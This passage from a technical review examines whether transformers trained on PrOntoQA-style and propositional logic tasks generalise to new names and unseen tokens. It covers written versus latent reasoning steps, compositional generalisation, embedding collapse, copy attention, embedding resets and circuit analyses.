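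The barrier probably doesn't explain the failures on PrOntoQA, because it concerns growth with the length of the chain, and two hops is a short chain. Also, a model that knows how often each word occurs can rule out the distractor, whose category occurs only once, by looking at only a handful of words, no matter how many hops the proof takes. Measured by the number of words a model must look at, PrOntoQA is easy at any length, and a model could learn to answer long problems directly without learning to chain.

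### Written, latent and absent steps on PrOntoQA and ProsQA

The most direct comparisons on PrOntoQA come from research on latent reasoning, in which a model computes intermediate vectors instead of writing words. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called Coconut. After reading the question, the model feeds its final internal vector back in as the next input several times before answering. Training begins with fully written proofs and replaces the written steps with vectors one at a time, starting with the first. The remaining written steps still count towards the loss, so they guide what the vectors contain.

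Two later papers repeated parts of this comparison. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Leong and colleagues, 2026) used PrOntoQA, and Rizvi-Martel and colleagues used ProsQA. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Experiment | No steps | Written steps | Latent steps, trained from written ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA, Hao and colleagues | 93.8 | 98.8 | 99.8 |
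| PrOntoQA, Chen and colleagues | 78.6 | 80.8 | 97.4 |
| ProsQA, Hao and colleagues | 76.7 | 77.5 | 97.0 |
| ProsQA, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues | – | 85.3 | 99.0 |

Training on written steps helped surprisingly little, adding five points in one experiment, about two in another and less than one in the third. By contrast, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the same method raised the accuracy of Hao and colleagues' model from 16.5% to 42.9%.

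In ProsQA, categories branch, and the written proofs contain only the correct path. If Fae is both a bompus and a kerpus, the model has to choose one for its first line before it has explored either branch. The hop is easy once the model has chosen, but choosing may require looking several hops ahead. Hao and colleagues found that models which chose the wrong branch often invented a premise to recover, or ended at a category that the question hadn't asked about. So written steps turn a two-hop problem into two one-hop problems only when there is a single path to follow, as in the linear version of PrOntoQA.

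The training schedule accounts for much of latent reasoning's apparent advantage in the last column of the table. Hao and colleagues gradually removed the written steps without putting any vectors in their place. The resulting model answered immediately and scored 99.9% on PrOntoQA and 95.5% on ProsQA, compared with 93.8% and 76.7% for models trained on answers from the start. Results from Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also support this explanation. The GPT-2 they studied scored just as well without its vectors, and three other models they tested lost at most one point.

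Written steps could help by adding computation at test time or by changing what a model learns during training. These models did well without the extra computation, so the gain must have come from training. Accuracy can't show whether they learned to chain hops internally or learned a better cue. The finding also depends on the model. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained a two-layer model from scratch on a simplified ProsQA, removing its vectors cut accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%.

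Latent steps did not improve accuracy without written steps to guide them. Chen and colleagues got 78.6% on PrOntoQA with unguided latent steps, the same as with no steps. This fits Abbe and colleagues' argument that giving a model room to compute does not replace showing it what to compute, though their theory concerns much longer chains.

#### Why the baselines disagree

Answer-only scores on PrOntoQA vary a lot, and they don't all measure the same thing. Hao and colleagues report 93.8%, Dilgren and Wiegreffe 87.9%, Lin and colleagues about 80%, and Chen and colleagues 78.6%.

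Hao and colleagues started from GPT-2's pretrained weights, trained for up to 50 passes over 9,000 problems and kept the checkpoint that did best on validation problems. Lin and colleagues used 500,000 problems but started from random weights. Hao and colleagues' model scored higher, even though its problems had up to six steps instead of two. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that answer-only training does well from pretrained weights.

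The 78.6% is harder to interpret because Chen and colleagues don't describe their training setup for PrOntoQA. In their main experiments, on GSM8K, they started every model from a GPT-2 already trained on full written solutions for 11 passes. If they did the same for PrOntoQA, even their answer-only model had already been trained to write proofs.

On ProsQA, the two scores for written steps differ by almost eight points. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues ran one random seed and report accuracy on 300 validation problems. They chose the checkpoint that did best on those same problems, which pushes the score up. Hao and colleagues used 500 separate test problems. Each score has a sampling error of about two points. Accuracy with written steps also depended on model size, ranging from 72.7% for a model with 135 million parameters to 98.3% for one with 1.7 billion, where latent steps had almost no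 advantage left. Comparisons within a row of the table are therefore much safer than comparisons between rows.

None of these papers reports a test on held-out words. The models saw the same kinds of invented names in training and testing, so a written proof about zumpuses could rely on learned associations with "zumpus" just as a direct answer could. The table shows how well each method works with familiar vocabulary, but not which is best at learning a rule that applies to any name.

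### New combinations of familiar steps

If training on written reasoning steps teaches a model separate operations, the model should be able to combine them in new ways. Two papers tested this and reached opposite conclusions.

Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, used a world of 2,000 entities and 200 relations, much like the one in Pengmei and colleagues' composition task. Their models learned all the individual facts but saw no combinations of a reserved 5% of them. A model trained without written steps never learned to combine the reserved facts, even after millions of updates. A model trained with written steps was nearly perfect on combinations of the other facts within about 4,000 updates and made large gains on combinations of the reserved ones.

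They explain this by the training objective. Without steps, the model has to match an unfamiliar question directly to an answer. Writing out the steps splits the possible error into two parts: how far the first step departs from what the model has practised, and how far the answer does, given that step. Both are small if the model knows the individual facts. Making the second hop wrong in fewer than a fifth of the training examples did little damage, but errors in both hops did much more, even at a rate of 5% or 10%.

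The test certainly uses new combinations of facts, and the result is strong evidence of generalization to them. Yao, Ren and colleagues describe it as a test of new pairs of relations, but reserving facts for the test doesn't guarantee that the pairs are new. For example, "Ann's sister's employer" and "Beth's sister's employer" rest on different facts but use the same pair of relations.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue that written reasoning mostly reproduces patterns from the training data. Their models manipulate short strings of letters using two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, turning APPLE into PPLEA. Each problem applies two operations in a row, and the model writes the intermediate string before the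 answer.

The models got everything right on combinations of operations they had seen in training. Zhao and colleagues also trained models on three of the four possible pairs and tested them on the fourth, which moves the first letter to the end twice. Only 0.01% of answers were right, although the intermediate string was right every time. For APPLE, the model should write PPLEA and then PLEAP. Zhao and colleagues report that models fall back on the most similar pair from training, which here would mean replacing the letters of PPLEA to get CCYRN.

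This is a real failure, but the training data helps explain it. There were only two operations, so with one pair withheld, the next step in every training problem that began by moving a letter was to replace the letters. A model that learned "after moving, replace" would fit all the data, just as Marcus's network fitted its even numbers by always ending its output in 0. The earlier experiment on six-bit numbers withheld one pair out of 49, so the training data still contained plenty of evidence that any operation could follow any other.

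Another of their tests produced the reverse pattern. Models trained only to replace and then move were asked to move and then replace. Every answer was right, but every intermediate string was wrong. The order doesn't affect the result, so the model could carry out the operations in the order it knew, going from APPLE to NCCYR to CCYRN. Zhao and colleagues call this unfaithful reasoning, but the written steps do lead to the answer. The model seems to have ignored the order in the instructions and accurately recorded the steps it took, which is a different fault from writing steps unrelated to the answer.

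Accuracy was also zero whenever the test included an operation that had never occurred in training. This provides little evidence about reasoning, because the prompt didn't explain what the new operation did, whereas the premises of a PrOntoQA problem do explain a new category.

The theory behind the paper doesn't settle the matter either. For a loss between 0 and *B*, Zhao and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

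test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ)/2n)

where *n* is the number of training examples and Δ measures how much the test data differ from the training data, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Once Δ reaches ½, the middle term alone is as large as the biggest possible loss, so the inequality holds for every model, good or bad. An out-of-vocabulary test has no problems in common with the training data, which makes Δ equal to 1. The bound is then compatible with a perfect score and with complete failure.

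Their most informative result may be how few examples of the missing kind the models needed. In continued training, a share of about 0.015% was generally enough for a model to learn that kind quickly. A model that had to relearn the operations from nothing would presumably need far more. More likely, it already had the operations and lacked only evidence that they could be combined in that order.

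The two papers can be reconciled by comparing what the second step requires. In Yao, Ren and colleagues' world, the second step looks up a fact about the entity the model has just written, and the model has practised exactly that lookup. In Zhao and colleagues' strings, the second step requires an operation that the model has never performed in that position. PrOntoQA is closer to the first case, because every line of a proof applies the same hop, and one hop can always follow another. New words don't change that pattern, but they require the model to write tokens it may never have produced before, such as "blicket".

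## Unseen tokens: copying and collapsed embeddings

A model can apply the hop correctly to every familiar word and still fail on a new one. Take a version of the Fae problem in which both categories are unseen tokens:

> Fae is a blicket. Each blicket is not fast. Each dax is fast. True or false: Fae is fast.

A model that writes out its reasoning has to produce the line "Fae is a blicket", although "blicket" was never the right next word in training. A model that only answers True or False avoids that problem but still has to distinguish "blicket" from "dax". If the two tokens have almost the same vector, the premises seem to contradict each other. Neither difficulty involves logic, so a poor score on unseen tokens doesn't show that a model lacks the rule.

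### Choosing a label for new symbols

Boix-Adserà and colleagues treat labelling a text and outputting one of its symbols as separate problems. Their simplest labelling task, same/different, has two templates, αα (labelled +1) and αβ (labelled −1). The training data might contain AA and BB (+1) and AB and BA (−1). The test uses strings such as CC and CD, whose symbols never occurred in training.

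They prove that a fully connected network, which has no attention, can't learn this task from any amount of data. Marcus's objection therefore holds for such networks. The network has a separate input unit for each symbol at each position, so C in first place and C in second place activate unrelated units. No training example activates either unit, so the network can't learn that they stand for the same symbol. By symmetry, its output averaged over random starting weights is the same for CC and CD.

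A comparison of examples that share no symbols shows why attention helps. Let K be a measure of how similar two strings look to a network, and arrange four comparisons in a matrix:

N = [ K(AA, BB)  K(AA, BC) ; K(BC, AA)  K(AB, CD) ]

The first row compares a "same" string with one of each kind, and the second row does this for a "different" string. A fully connected network compares strings position by position. No pair here agrees at any position, so all four entries are equal. This makes N singular, and the network can't separate the two templates. Attention also compares positions within a string, and these match in AA and CC but not in AB and CD. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that, with attention, N is almost always non-singular for any finite set of templates that don't overlap.

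From this they derive a bound on the error. Let *f*(x) be the trained model's output on a new string and *y* the correct label. With probability at least 1 − δ − exp(−cn),

|f(x) − y| ≤ C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ)

where *n* is the number of training examples, *c* and *C* are constants that depend on the task, and ρ measures the diversity of the symbols. To find ρ, take the symbol that is most likely to appear in a wildcard slot of some template and divide 1 by its probability. If same/different draws on 200 equally common symbols, each has a 2 in 200 chance of appearing in a "different" string, so ρ = 100 and the second term is 0.1C. Halving it requires 800 symbols. Millions more examples with the same 200 symbols don't reduce it at all. A single very common word also does damage, because if "felpus" occurred in half of all problems, ρ could be no greater than 2.

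The theorem covers true-or-false questions like the one about Fae, but it assumes an idealised model that has one layer, is infinitely wide and trains only its final weights. The test problem also has to fit a template from the training data. This is realistic for three-sentence problems, but two PrOntoQA problems with twenty-five sentences will rarely share a template. The bound contains an unknown constant, so it shows how error should fall as diversity increases but can't be used to predict a particular score.

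In experiments, ordinary two-layer transformers became more accurate on unseen symbols with more training data. Those experiments used as many symbols as training examples, so they don't show whether the additional examples or the additional symbols mattered. Adding one trainable number *a* to each attention head makes it easier for the head to match identical symbols, and this cut the data needed by about a factor of ten on several tasks.

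### Writing a symbol that never occurred in training

Outputting a new symbol is harder. In the simplest such task, the model must copy a single input symbol. It is trained on A → A, B → B and so on, then tested on D → D.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that a transformer with a single attention layer and wide embeddings makes no progress on this test at the start of training. With only one symbol to attend to, the model's score for output *v* given input *x* reduces to

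score = w_xᵀ A w_v

where *w* is a symbol's vector (the same one for input and output) and *A* is a matrix of trained weights. Early training changes *A* mostly by adding multiples of *wᵢwᵢ*ᵀ for the training symbols *i*. That raises the score for copying D by an amount proportional to

(w_D · w_A)² + (w_D · w_B)² + …

Two random vectors of length 1 in *d* dimensions have an average squared dot product of 1/*d*. With 1,000 dimensions, training a model to copy A therefore helps it copy D about a thousandth as much as it helps it copy A. This benefit goes to zero as the embeddings get wider, so larger models do worse at this task.

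Their remedy adds a trainable multiple of the identity matrix, *b*I, to *A*. This adds *b*(w_D · w_D) to the score for copying D, which is as large as the corresponding increase for A, so training the model to copy any symbol now improves its copying of all of them. In a full GPT-2, this change and the earlier one add 288 parameters to the existing 117 million. The two changes also slightly improved the model's predictions of Wikipedia text, reducing perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts) from 16.83 to 16.40 on the larger of two datasets.

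The proof covers only the start of training and a one-symbol input, but fully trained models failed in the same way in experiments. Some heads in the pretrained GPT-2 already have weights that resemble the added identity matrix. Boix-Adserà and colleagues suggest this might explain why a pretrained GPT-2 learns template tasks from less data than one with random weights.

### Propositional logic with reserved tokens

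Lazić and colleagues tested larger models on problems that require both labelling and copying. Each problem has facts, rules of the form "if A and B then C", and a query. The model writes out forward chaining. It lists the known facts, applies a rule, adds the new fact to the list, and repeats until it derives the query or no rule yields anything new. Then it answers yes or no. Problems contain 5 to 20 symbols and up to 40 rules, and half of the queries are true.

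The models had 10 layers, 1,024-dimensional embeddings and 60 to 75 million parameters. They trained for 50,000 steps on batches of 256 newly generated problems, a total of 12.8 million, with the loss computed only on the reasoning and answer. The training vocabulary contained 150, 600, 2,400 or 9,600 symbols, each a single token. Another 100 tokens were reserved and never occurred in training. Each test used 2,048 problems in which all the symbols were familiar, the query was an unseen token, or all the symbols were unseen tokens.

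The team compared a standard transformer with one that also had copy attention. Its extra attention heads select positions in the text and add the raw embeddings of the tokens there to the model's final vector. To write "blicket", the model then only has to attend to an earlier "blicket" rather than carry the word's identity through ten layers. Copy attention builds on the *b*I idea but uses separate heads for copying.

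All the models did well on familiar symbols. These are the results on unseen ones:

| Embeddings during training | Standard transformer | With copy attention |
|---|---|---|
| Trained normally | Fails on an unseen query and when all symbols are unseen | Handles an unseen query if training used enough symbols; fails when all symbols are unseen |
| Frozen at their random starting values | Generalises to unseen symbols | Generalises, with higher accuracy or from fewer training symbols |
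| Reset to random values every 100 steps | Generalises if training used enough symbols | Generalises, with less need for many training symbols |
| Reset every 100 steps, but only for the first 10,000 steps | Fails once the resets stop | Generalises, except with only 150 training symbols |

The standard model with frozen embeddings is the most informative case. It has the same architecture and training data as the standard model that failed (top row) and differs only in how its embeddings are treated. That failure therefore can't mean that a standard transformer is unable to learn forward chaining for arbitrary symbols.

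With copy attention and normal training, the models with 600, 2,400 and 9,600 symbols all handled an unseen query early in training, but only the 9,600-symbol model kept the ability. A model can thus learn to copy new symbols and later lose that skill while still doing well on familiar ones, so ordinary validation would not detect the loss.

Freezing the embeddings isn't practical for a language model, because the embeddings of ordinary words need to carry meaning. Lazić and colleagues trained small models on web text and found that freezing the embeddings made predictions considerably worse, while copy attention slightly improved them.

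### A proof with the wrong word in it

The written steps show where the standard model goes wrong. In one example from Lazić and colleagues, the two rules are that enchanting implies blicket and that perfect implies silly, where "blicket" stands in for the unseen token. The only fact is enchanting, and the query is blicket, which can be proved by applying the first rule once.

| Step | Correct proof | What the model wrote |
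|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enchanting implies blicket, so add blicket. | Enchanting implies perfect, so add perfect. |
| 2 | – | Enchanting implies ugliest, so add ugliest. |
| 3 | – | Perfect implies silly, so add silly. |
| Answer | Yes | No |

Every error in this proof comes from the model's failure to write one token, "blicket". In step 1, it found the right rule and copied the first half correctly, then wrote a familiar word where "blicket" belonged. In step 2, it seems to have applied the same rule again and substituted another word. Step 3 is a sound inference from the false fact it had just written. The final "no" is also consistent with its list of facts, which doesn't include blicket.

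A second example doesn't require a rule. The unseen token is both one of the given facts and the query, so the correct answer is yes. But the model copied the other four facts, left out the unseen one and answered no.

In most of the mistakes, the model answered no when the answer was yes. This is expected if the model can't write the queried symbol, because it then can't record that it has proved it. A model that always answered no would be right about half the time, because half of the queries are false. Judged by accuracy alone, this copying failure could therefore look like guessing.

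The training objective explains why the model tends not to write the token. The softmax gives every vocabulary entry some probability at every position, and lowering the probability of an entry that didn't come next reduces the loss. For a reserved token, this applies at every scored position in 12.8 million problems, and no training example shows the token being copied when the context calls for it.

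### Why unseen tokens end up alike

Copy attention fixes the output problem for a single unseen token but fails when every symbol is unseen. Lazić and colleagues attribute this failure to a collapse in which the vectors of the unseen tokens come to point in nearly the same direction during training. Their models use the same matrix for input and output, so the tokens become hard to tell apart in both.

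A short calculation shows how this defeats copying. Suppose copy attention selects "blicket" and adds its vector to the output. If all unseen vectors have length ‖*w*‖, this raises the score of "blicket" above the score of "dax" by

‖w‖² (1 − cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. For perpendicular vectors, cos θ is 0 and the gap is ‖*w*‖². If cos θ is 0.9, the gap shrinks to a tenth of that, and any small disturbance can make the model write the wrong word.

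#### The contraction lemma

Lazić and colleagues prove a lemma about how such a collapse can happen. Let *Wᵢ* and *Wⱼ* be the output vectors of two tokens that never occur as labels. After one step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest training algorithm, the new vectors *Wᵢ*′ and *Wⱼ*′ satisfy

‖Wᵢ′ − Wⱼ′‖ ≤ (1 − λη + ηr²p) ‖Wᵢ − Wⱼ‖

Here η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of weight decay, *r* is the maximum length of the model's final vector, and *p* is the highest probability the model gives either token on any training example. The vectors must move closer together whenever *r*²*p* < λ. Layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size, keeps *r* bounded. As the model learns that the tokens never come next, *p* approaches zero, so the inequality eventually holds.

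The settings in the experiments allow a check on how much contraction this guarantees. Weight decay was 0.001 and the peak learning rate 0.0001, so with *p* at zero the distance shrinks by a factor of 1 − 10⁻⁷ per step. Over the whole run, that gives

(1 − 10⁻⁷)^50,000 ≈ 0.995

The distance falls by about 0.5%. Halving it would take nearly seven million steps. These estimates assume the peak learning rate throughout, but the actual schedule began and ended at a tenth of that rate, so the real drop would be even smaller. A 0.5% change can't turn vectors that start out almost perpendicular into near copies of each other.

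The proof does support a slightly stronger result than the lemma. Before Lazić and colleagues take the bound, the exact update for the difference *D* = *Wⱼ* − *Wᵢ* is

D′ = (1 − λη) D − η · average(pₙ φₙ φₙᵀ) D

where φₙ is the model's final vector on example *n* and *pₙ* lies between the two tokens' probabilities on it. For a small learning rate, the last term pulls the vectors together, whereas the lemma allows for the possibility that it pushes them apart. Some contraction should therefore happen even without weight decay. However, this term acts only along directions that the final vectors occupy, and it fades as *pₙ* falls.

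The models that collapsed were trained with AdamW, not SGD. AdamW is a standard optimiser for transformers that adapts the step size for each weight separately, and the lemma doesn't cover it. The collapse also appeared with weight decay set to zero, although stronger decay made it worse. So the lemma describes a real tendency, but it doesn't by itself explain the collapse in these experiments.

#### A shared push

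Vectors can also come to point the same way without getting any closer together. Suppose the unseen tokens start as perpendicular vectors of length 1, and training adds the same vector of length *s* to all of them. The differences between them don't change, but if the shift is perpendicular to all of them, their cosine similarity becomes

cos θ = s² / (s² + 1)

A shift of length 3 gives 0.9. Layer normalisation then rescales each vector, which shrinks the difference between any two to about a third of its former size.

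Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, explain that every training step pushes the output vectors of all untrained tokens away from the model's average final vector. This shared direction lets the model give all of these tokens very low scores at once. They use it to search published models for tokens that are in the vocabulary but hardly appeared in training. In the largest GPT-2, they tested 999 candidates and confirmed 67 that they could hardly get the model to repeat. Many are fragments of online usernames.

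AdamW could make the shared push much stronger. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, start from the gradient for token *i*'s output vector when the correct token is *t* and the model's final vector is *h*:

gᵢ = (pᵢ − 1) h if i = t, and pᵢ h otherwise

These gradients add up to zero over the vocabulary, so under SGD the average embedding stays where it is. An unseen token's update is tiny because *pᵢ* is tiny. Adam, the algorithm underlying AdamW, divides each update by the recent typical size of that weight's gradients. This enlarges the updates of rare tokens, so the updates no longer add up to zero and the average drifts from the origin. In a GPT-2 trained on 20 billion tokens of web text, the average embedding was 0.82 times as long as a typical embedding. When Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk used one common scale for all tokens, this ratio fell to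 0.03.

They studied ordinary vocabulary, so applying their result to reserved tokens is an inference, but an effect of the required size is plausible. If an embedding of 1,024 numbers has length 1, a typical entry is about 0.03. Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step while its gradient keeps the same sign. At a rate of 0.0001, a consistent push could move every entry by 0.03 in about 300 steps and raise the cosine similarity between embeddings to 0.9 in about 900. Real gradients are less consistent, but 50,000 steps allow for much slower movement. Unlike the lemma's mechanism, this one is fast enough and works without weight decay. Retraining the logic models with the common scale would test it directly.

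### Resetting the embeddings

Resetting embeddings during training predates the collapse explanation. *Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024) used it to preserve what the paper calls structural in-context learning, the ability to do a task regardless of what a given word's embedding contains. For example, a reader can tell that "gluck" is a noun and "wug" an adjective in "the gluck is wug" without knowing either word. The paper tests for this ability by replacing the word's embedding with a random vector.

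In several versions of BERT, this ability appeared early in training and then fell to chance, while the models continued to handle familiar words. Pythia-1.4B, a model that generates text, showed the same pattern on a syllogism:

> All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are …

The letters stand for single tokens, and the score is the probability the model gives Z relative to Y. During training, Pythia's score with familiar letters rose to nearly 100%. With a random vector for X, the score rose briefly and then fell below 50%.

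GPT-2 large did even worse, falling from 0.933 with familiar letters to 0.02 with a random X. Guessing would give 0.5, so the model must be doing something else. It may be copying whatever followed "All X are" earlier in the text, which was Y, the wrong answer. Anand and colleagues don't test this explanation.

They then fine-tuned GPT-2 large for 2,000 steps on Wikipedia text, replacing about 10% of the tokens in each batch with random vectors and restoring the original embeddings after every step. The score with a random X rose from 0.02 to 0.927, while the score with familiar letters barely changed, at 0.923. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same text left performance with a random X well below chance. None of this text was chosen to teach syllogisms, so the model must already have had most of what it needed for the inference and lacked only practice with unfamiliar vectors.

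The models trained from scratch used active forgetting, which resets all the embeddings at regular intervals. The model can't store lasting information about a word in its embedding, so it has to rely on the context. In the synthetic task, the model reads a short sentence such as "dog is happy" and a query word, then writes a pattern of the two words that depends on whether the query is the noun or the adjective. For the query "dog", the answer is "happy dog dog". With active forgetting, the models were nearly perfect on random vectors. The task required them to output symbols they had never seen, although Lazić and colleagues say this work doesn't cover tasks that require copying symbols.

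Lazić and colleagues propose that resets help because they counteract embedding collapse. This is probably part of the explanation in their own experiments, since a reset gives all tokens, including the reserved ones, fresh and distinct vectors. It can't be the whole explanation for Anand and colleagues, who inserted new random vectors at test time. The models still failed, even though those vectors had never been trained and so could not have collapsed. In their synthetic task, the embeddings of trained words had moved into clusters far from the random starting vectors, so a fresh vector was unlike anything the later layers had learned to process. Resets also fix this problem by making random vectors a normal part of training.

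Two results from Lazić and colleagues also suggest that the problem has more than one cause. When they stopped the resets after 10,000 steps, the unseen tokens' embeddings collapsed again, to a cosine similarity of about 0.9, but the models with copy attention could still tell the symbols apart. Freezing or resetting only the embeddings of the logical symbols also worked worse than freezing or resetting those of the whole vocabulary, which the researchers had not expected and can't yet explain.

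### Treating names as names by design

Işık and Li avoid the problem by building a transformer whose answers can't depend on the choice of symbol. Someone first has to mark which tokens are interchangeable. The model then makes one copy of the text for each of these tokens that it contains. In the copy for "blicket", every "blicket" becomes a generic marker for "this symbol" and every other interchangeable token becomes a marker for "some other symbol":

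> Other is a this. Each this is not other. Each other is other. True or false: other is other.

Each copy loses most of the problem but keeps the positions of one word, such as "dax" or "fast". The same weights process every copy, and an extra attention step lets the copies exchange information. The score for writing "blicket" comes from the "blicket" copy, and the scores for True and False are averages over all copies.

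Renaming the symbols only changes the order of the copies. The copies share weights and the model averages them, so order makes no difference, and the renamed problem gets the same answer with the names changed to match. A new symbol needs no embedding of its own, so there is none to collapse. The guarantee about renaming is exact, whereas an earlier method from Işık's group, which gives each symbol a random vector plus a shared learned part, can give different answers for different random draws.

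The guarantee covers only names, so a model of this kind could still rely on a surface cue instead of logic, such as ignoring the category that occurs only once, and it would do so for every vocabulary. The design also requires one pass per symbol, and it fits formal languages better than English, where a word like "fast" is a replaceable name in one text and has a meaning in another.

### New names from old pieces, and Gemma's spare tokens

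If a new word consists of tokens from the training data, its pieces already have trained vectors, and the models of Lazić and colleagues handled such names well at familiar lengths. Models trained on names of four or five letters cut long names short and confused a long query with another symbol that began the same way, such as "abcde" with "abcdf". With names of five or six letters, they sometimes repeated the same symbols in a loop.

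Published models contain unseen tokens too. The vocabulary of Google's Gemma 3 has 262,144 entries, of which 99 are deliberately unused so that developers can give them a purpose later. Lazić and colleagues measured how similar their embeddings are in the instruction-tuned models:

| Model size (parameters) | Average cosine similarity, unused tokens | Average cosine similarity, 100 ordinary tokens |
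|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| 4 billion | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 12 billion | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| 27 billion | 0.24 | 0.01 |

The effect is much weaker in the larger models, which have wider embeddings. It was already present before instruction tuning, with similarities between 0.29 and 0.79.

They also fine-tuned the smallest model on logic problems with 80 symbols. It took under 500 steps to reach about 90% accuracy when the symbols were English adjectives or letters, and about 5,000 when they were unused tokens. The difference was consistently large across four runs for each kind of symbol, but collapsed embeddings are only one possible cause. The model has already learned to use the embeddings of letters and adjectives, and unused tokens would lack that advantage even if their vectors were fully distinct. Giving the unused tokens new random vectors before fine-tuning would separate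 the two explanations. The test used the same symbols as training, so the experiment measures how fast a model learns to use a new token, not whether it can reason with one immediately.

### How this fits the near-perfect score on new words

A standard transformer in these experiments failed as soon as the query was an unseen token. The standard GPT-2 that Lin and colleagues trained on every token scored nearly 100% on questions whose two words were absent from training. The setups differ in several ways that could explain this:

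| | Lin and colleagues | Lazić and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| New words | The name and the property in the question | The query, or every symbol |
| Are they unseen tokens? | Not stated | Yes |
| What the model writes | True or False | A full proof, then yes or no |
| Inference required | One hop | As many steps as the proof needs |
| Training problems | 500,000 (original task), reused | 12.8 million, always new |

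What follows is inference from comparing the two papers, since no experiment has varied these features one at a time.

Lin and colleagues don't describe how their tokenizer handles the new words, so it may have split them into familiar pieces. If so, this test is similar to the one with new multi-letter names, on which standard models also do well. But a common adjective such as "loud" would probably still have been a single unseen token.

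The answer format alone could account for much of the difference. True and False are familiar outputs, so the model never has to write "Rex" or "loud". The theorem that transformers can label texts with unseen symbols applies to this kind of task, and the theorem about copying doesn't. In the failed proofs above, every error began with a word that the model couldn't write. The cloze version of PrOntoQA would test this, because the model has to supply the adjective. If the format explains the difference, the same model should do far worse when that adjective is an unseen token.

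Collapse may not have mattered either. Under the stricter definition of the test, only the name and the property have to be new. Even if "Rex" and "loud" had identical vectors, the model could still distinguish them by their positions in "Rex is a felpus" and "Felpuses are not loud." Collapse would be a problem only if two new words played the same role, like "blicket" and "dax" above, and the definition doesn't require that.

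One-hop problems are easier, but it is less clear why the model did so badly on two hops. A two-hop problem can also have only the name and the property as new words, and the model still writes only True or False, so neither copying nor collapse explains the drop. The two-hop problems may also have had new categories, which the model would have had to tell apart. Or the way the model chained two hops inside its layers, without writing out the intermediate step, may have depended on particular words.

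These mechanisms also don't readily explain why answer-only training did worse. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for input and output. In answer-only training, True and False are the only labels, so the output loss pushes "felpus" away just as it does "blicket". In all-token training, "felpus" is often the correct next word and "blicket" never is, so the two should drift further apart. If unseen vectors had been the main difficulty, all-token training should have done worse than answer-only training, but it scored 30 points higher.

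## What the inside of trained models shows

A model can learn to judge deductions by counting letters. In *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2025) trained small transformers to decide whether a rule such as A → F follows from five others (A → B, B → C and so on). One two-layer model learned the task from answers alone. Its attention showed no sign that it linked one rule to the next, and further tests showed that it counted the distinct letters in the prompt. This worked because, in that version of the data, a valid chain always used all five rules and so had six letters, while a broken chain had seven.

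New letters would not have exposed this model, because renaming doesn't change the count. Looking inside a model can also help explain its success on familiar names. Suppose a model solves the Fae problem by carrying "the category Fae belongs to" from one premise to the next. That mechanism depends on a role rather than a stored association with "felpus", so it should also work for blicket. Nobody seems to have searched for either the mechanism or the association in the models that Lin and colleagues trained, so the evidence comes from other models on similar tasks.

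### Activation patching

Attention patterns show which positions a model draws on, but not whether the information affects its answer. Activation patching tests this by replacing some of the model's internal vectors, its activations, while it runs. The method needs two versions of a problem, called clean and corrupted:

> Clean: Fae is a felpus. Rex is a timpus. Felpuses are not fast. Each timpus is fast. True or false: Fae is fast.

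> Corrupted: Rex is a felpus. Fae is a timpus. Felpuses are not fast. Each timpus is fast. True or false: Fae is fast.

The answer is False for the first and True for the second. Every word occurs equally often in both, so counting words can't distinguish them.

1. Run the model on the clean problem and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted problem and record the answer.
3. Run it on the corrupted problem again, but replace one activation with the saved one from the clean run. If the answer moves back towards False, that activation carries information that matters.

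Let *d* be the model's score for False minus its score for True. The effect of the patch is then

(d_patched − d_corrupted) / (d_clean − d_corrupted)

If *d* is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 1.5 after the patch, the patch has restored 75% of the difference. Researchers repeat this for every layer, position and attention head. They also use ablation, which removes a component by setting its output to zero or to an average value. A circuit is a set of components that together perform a task.

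Patching shows where a model holds information but doesn't fully identify what that information is. If the corrupted problem also changed which category occurs twice, a successful patch could be restoring that count instead of the link between Fae and felpus.

### Circuits in models trained from scratch

After Maltoni and Ferrara removed the letter-counting cue, a six-layer model trained only on answers memorised 150,000 problems but did no better than chance on new ones. When training included written steps, a model with two layers and one attention head per layer got nearly everything right after training on 3,072 problems, although only about a fifth of runs succeeded within 250 passes through the data.

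The successful models relied on induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it. To continue a step that begins "A →", the head finds the premise that starts with A and copies the letter after the arrow. On average, 99.2% of its attention went to the right place. The head matches letters by identity, so it could in principle work for any letter. Maltoni and Ferrara observed these circuits but didn't patch them.

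In *A Study of Modus Ponens in Transformer Models*, Pirozelli and Cozman (2025) tested transformers on modus ponens without written steps. Each problem gives a starting letter, a final letter and six shuffled rules. The label is True if two rules can be applied in sequence from the starting letter (c → v, v → s) and False if only one can. Most models with two to six layers reached 99% accuracy. In one model with three layers of four heads each, ablating (removing) a single head in the second layer cut accuracy from 98.9% to 50%, which is chance. Removing any other single head left accuracy at 82% or more.

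Pirozelli and Cozman suggest that the heads detect individual rules and the feed-forward layers check memorised combinations of them. They count 422,500 combinations for two steps and 274 million for three, which would explain why their models failed on three-step problems. But most of these combinations are irrelevant, because their first rule doesn't begin with the starting letter. Excluding them leaves 26 × 25 = 650 for two steps and 26 × 25 × 24 = 15,600 for three, so memory limits are a poor explanation for the failure.

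The data also contain a cue that Pirozelli and Cozman don't mention. The rules left over in the middle form a chain of two in every True problem and a chain of four in every False one. A model could therefore answer correctly without using the starting letter.

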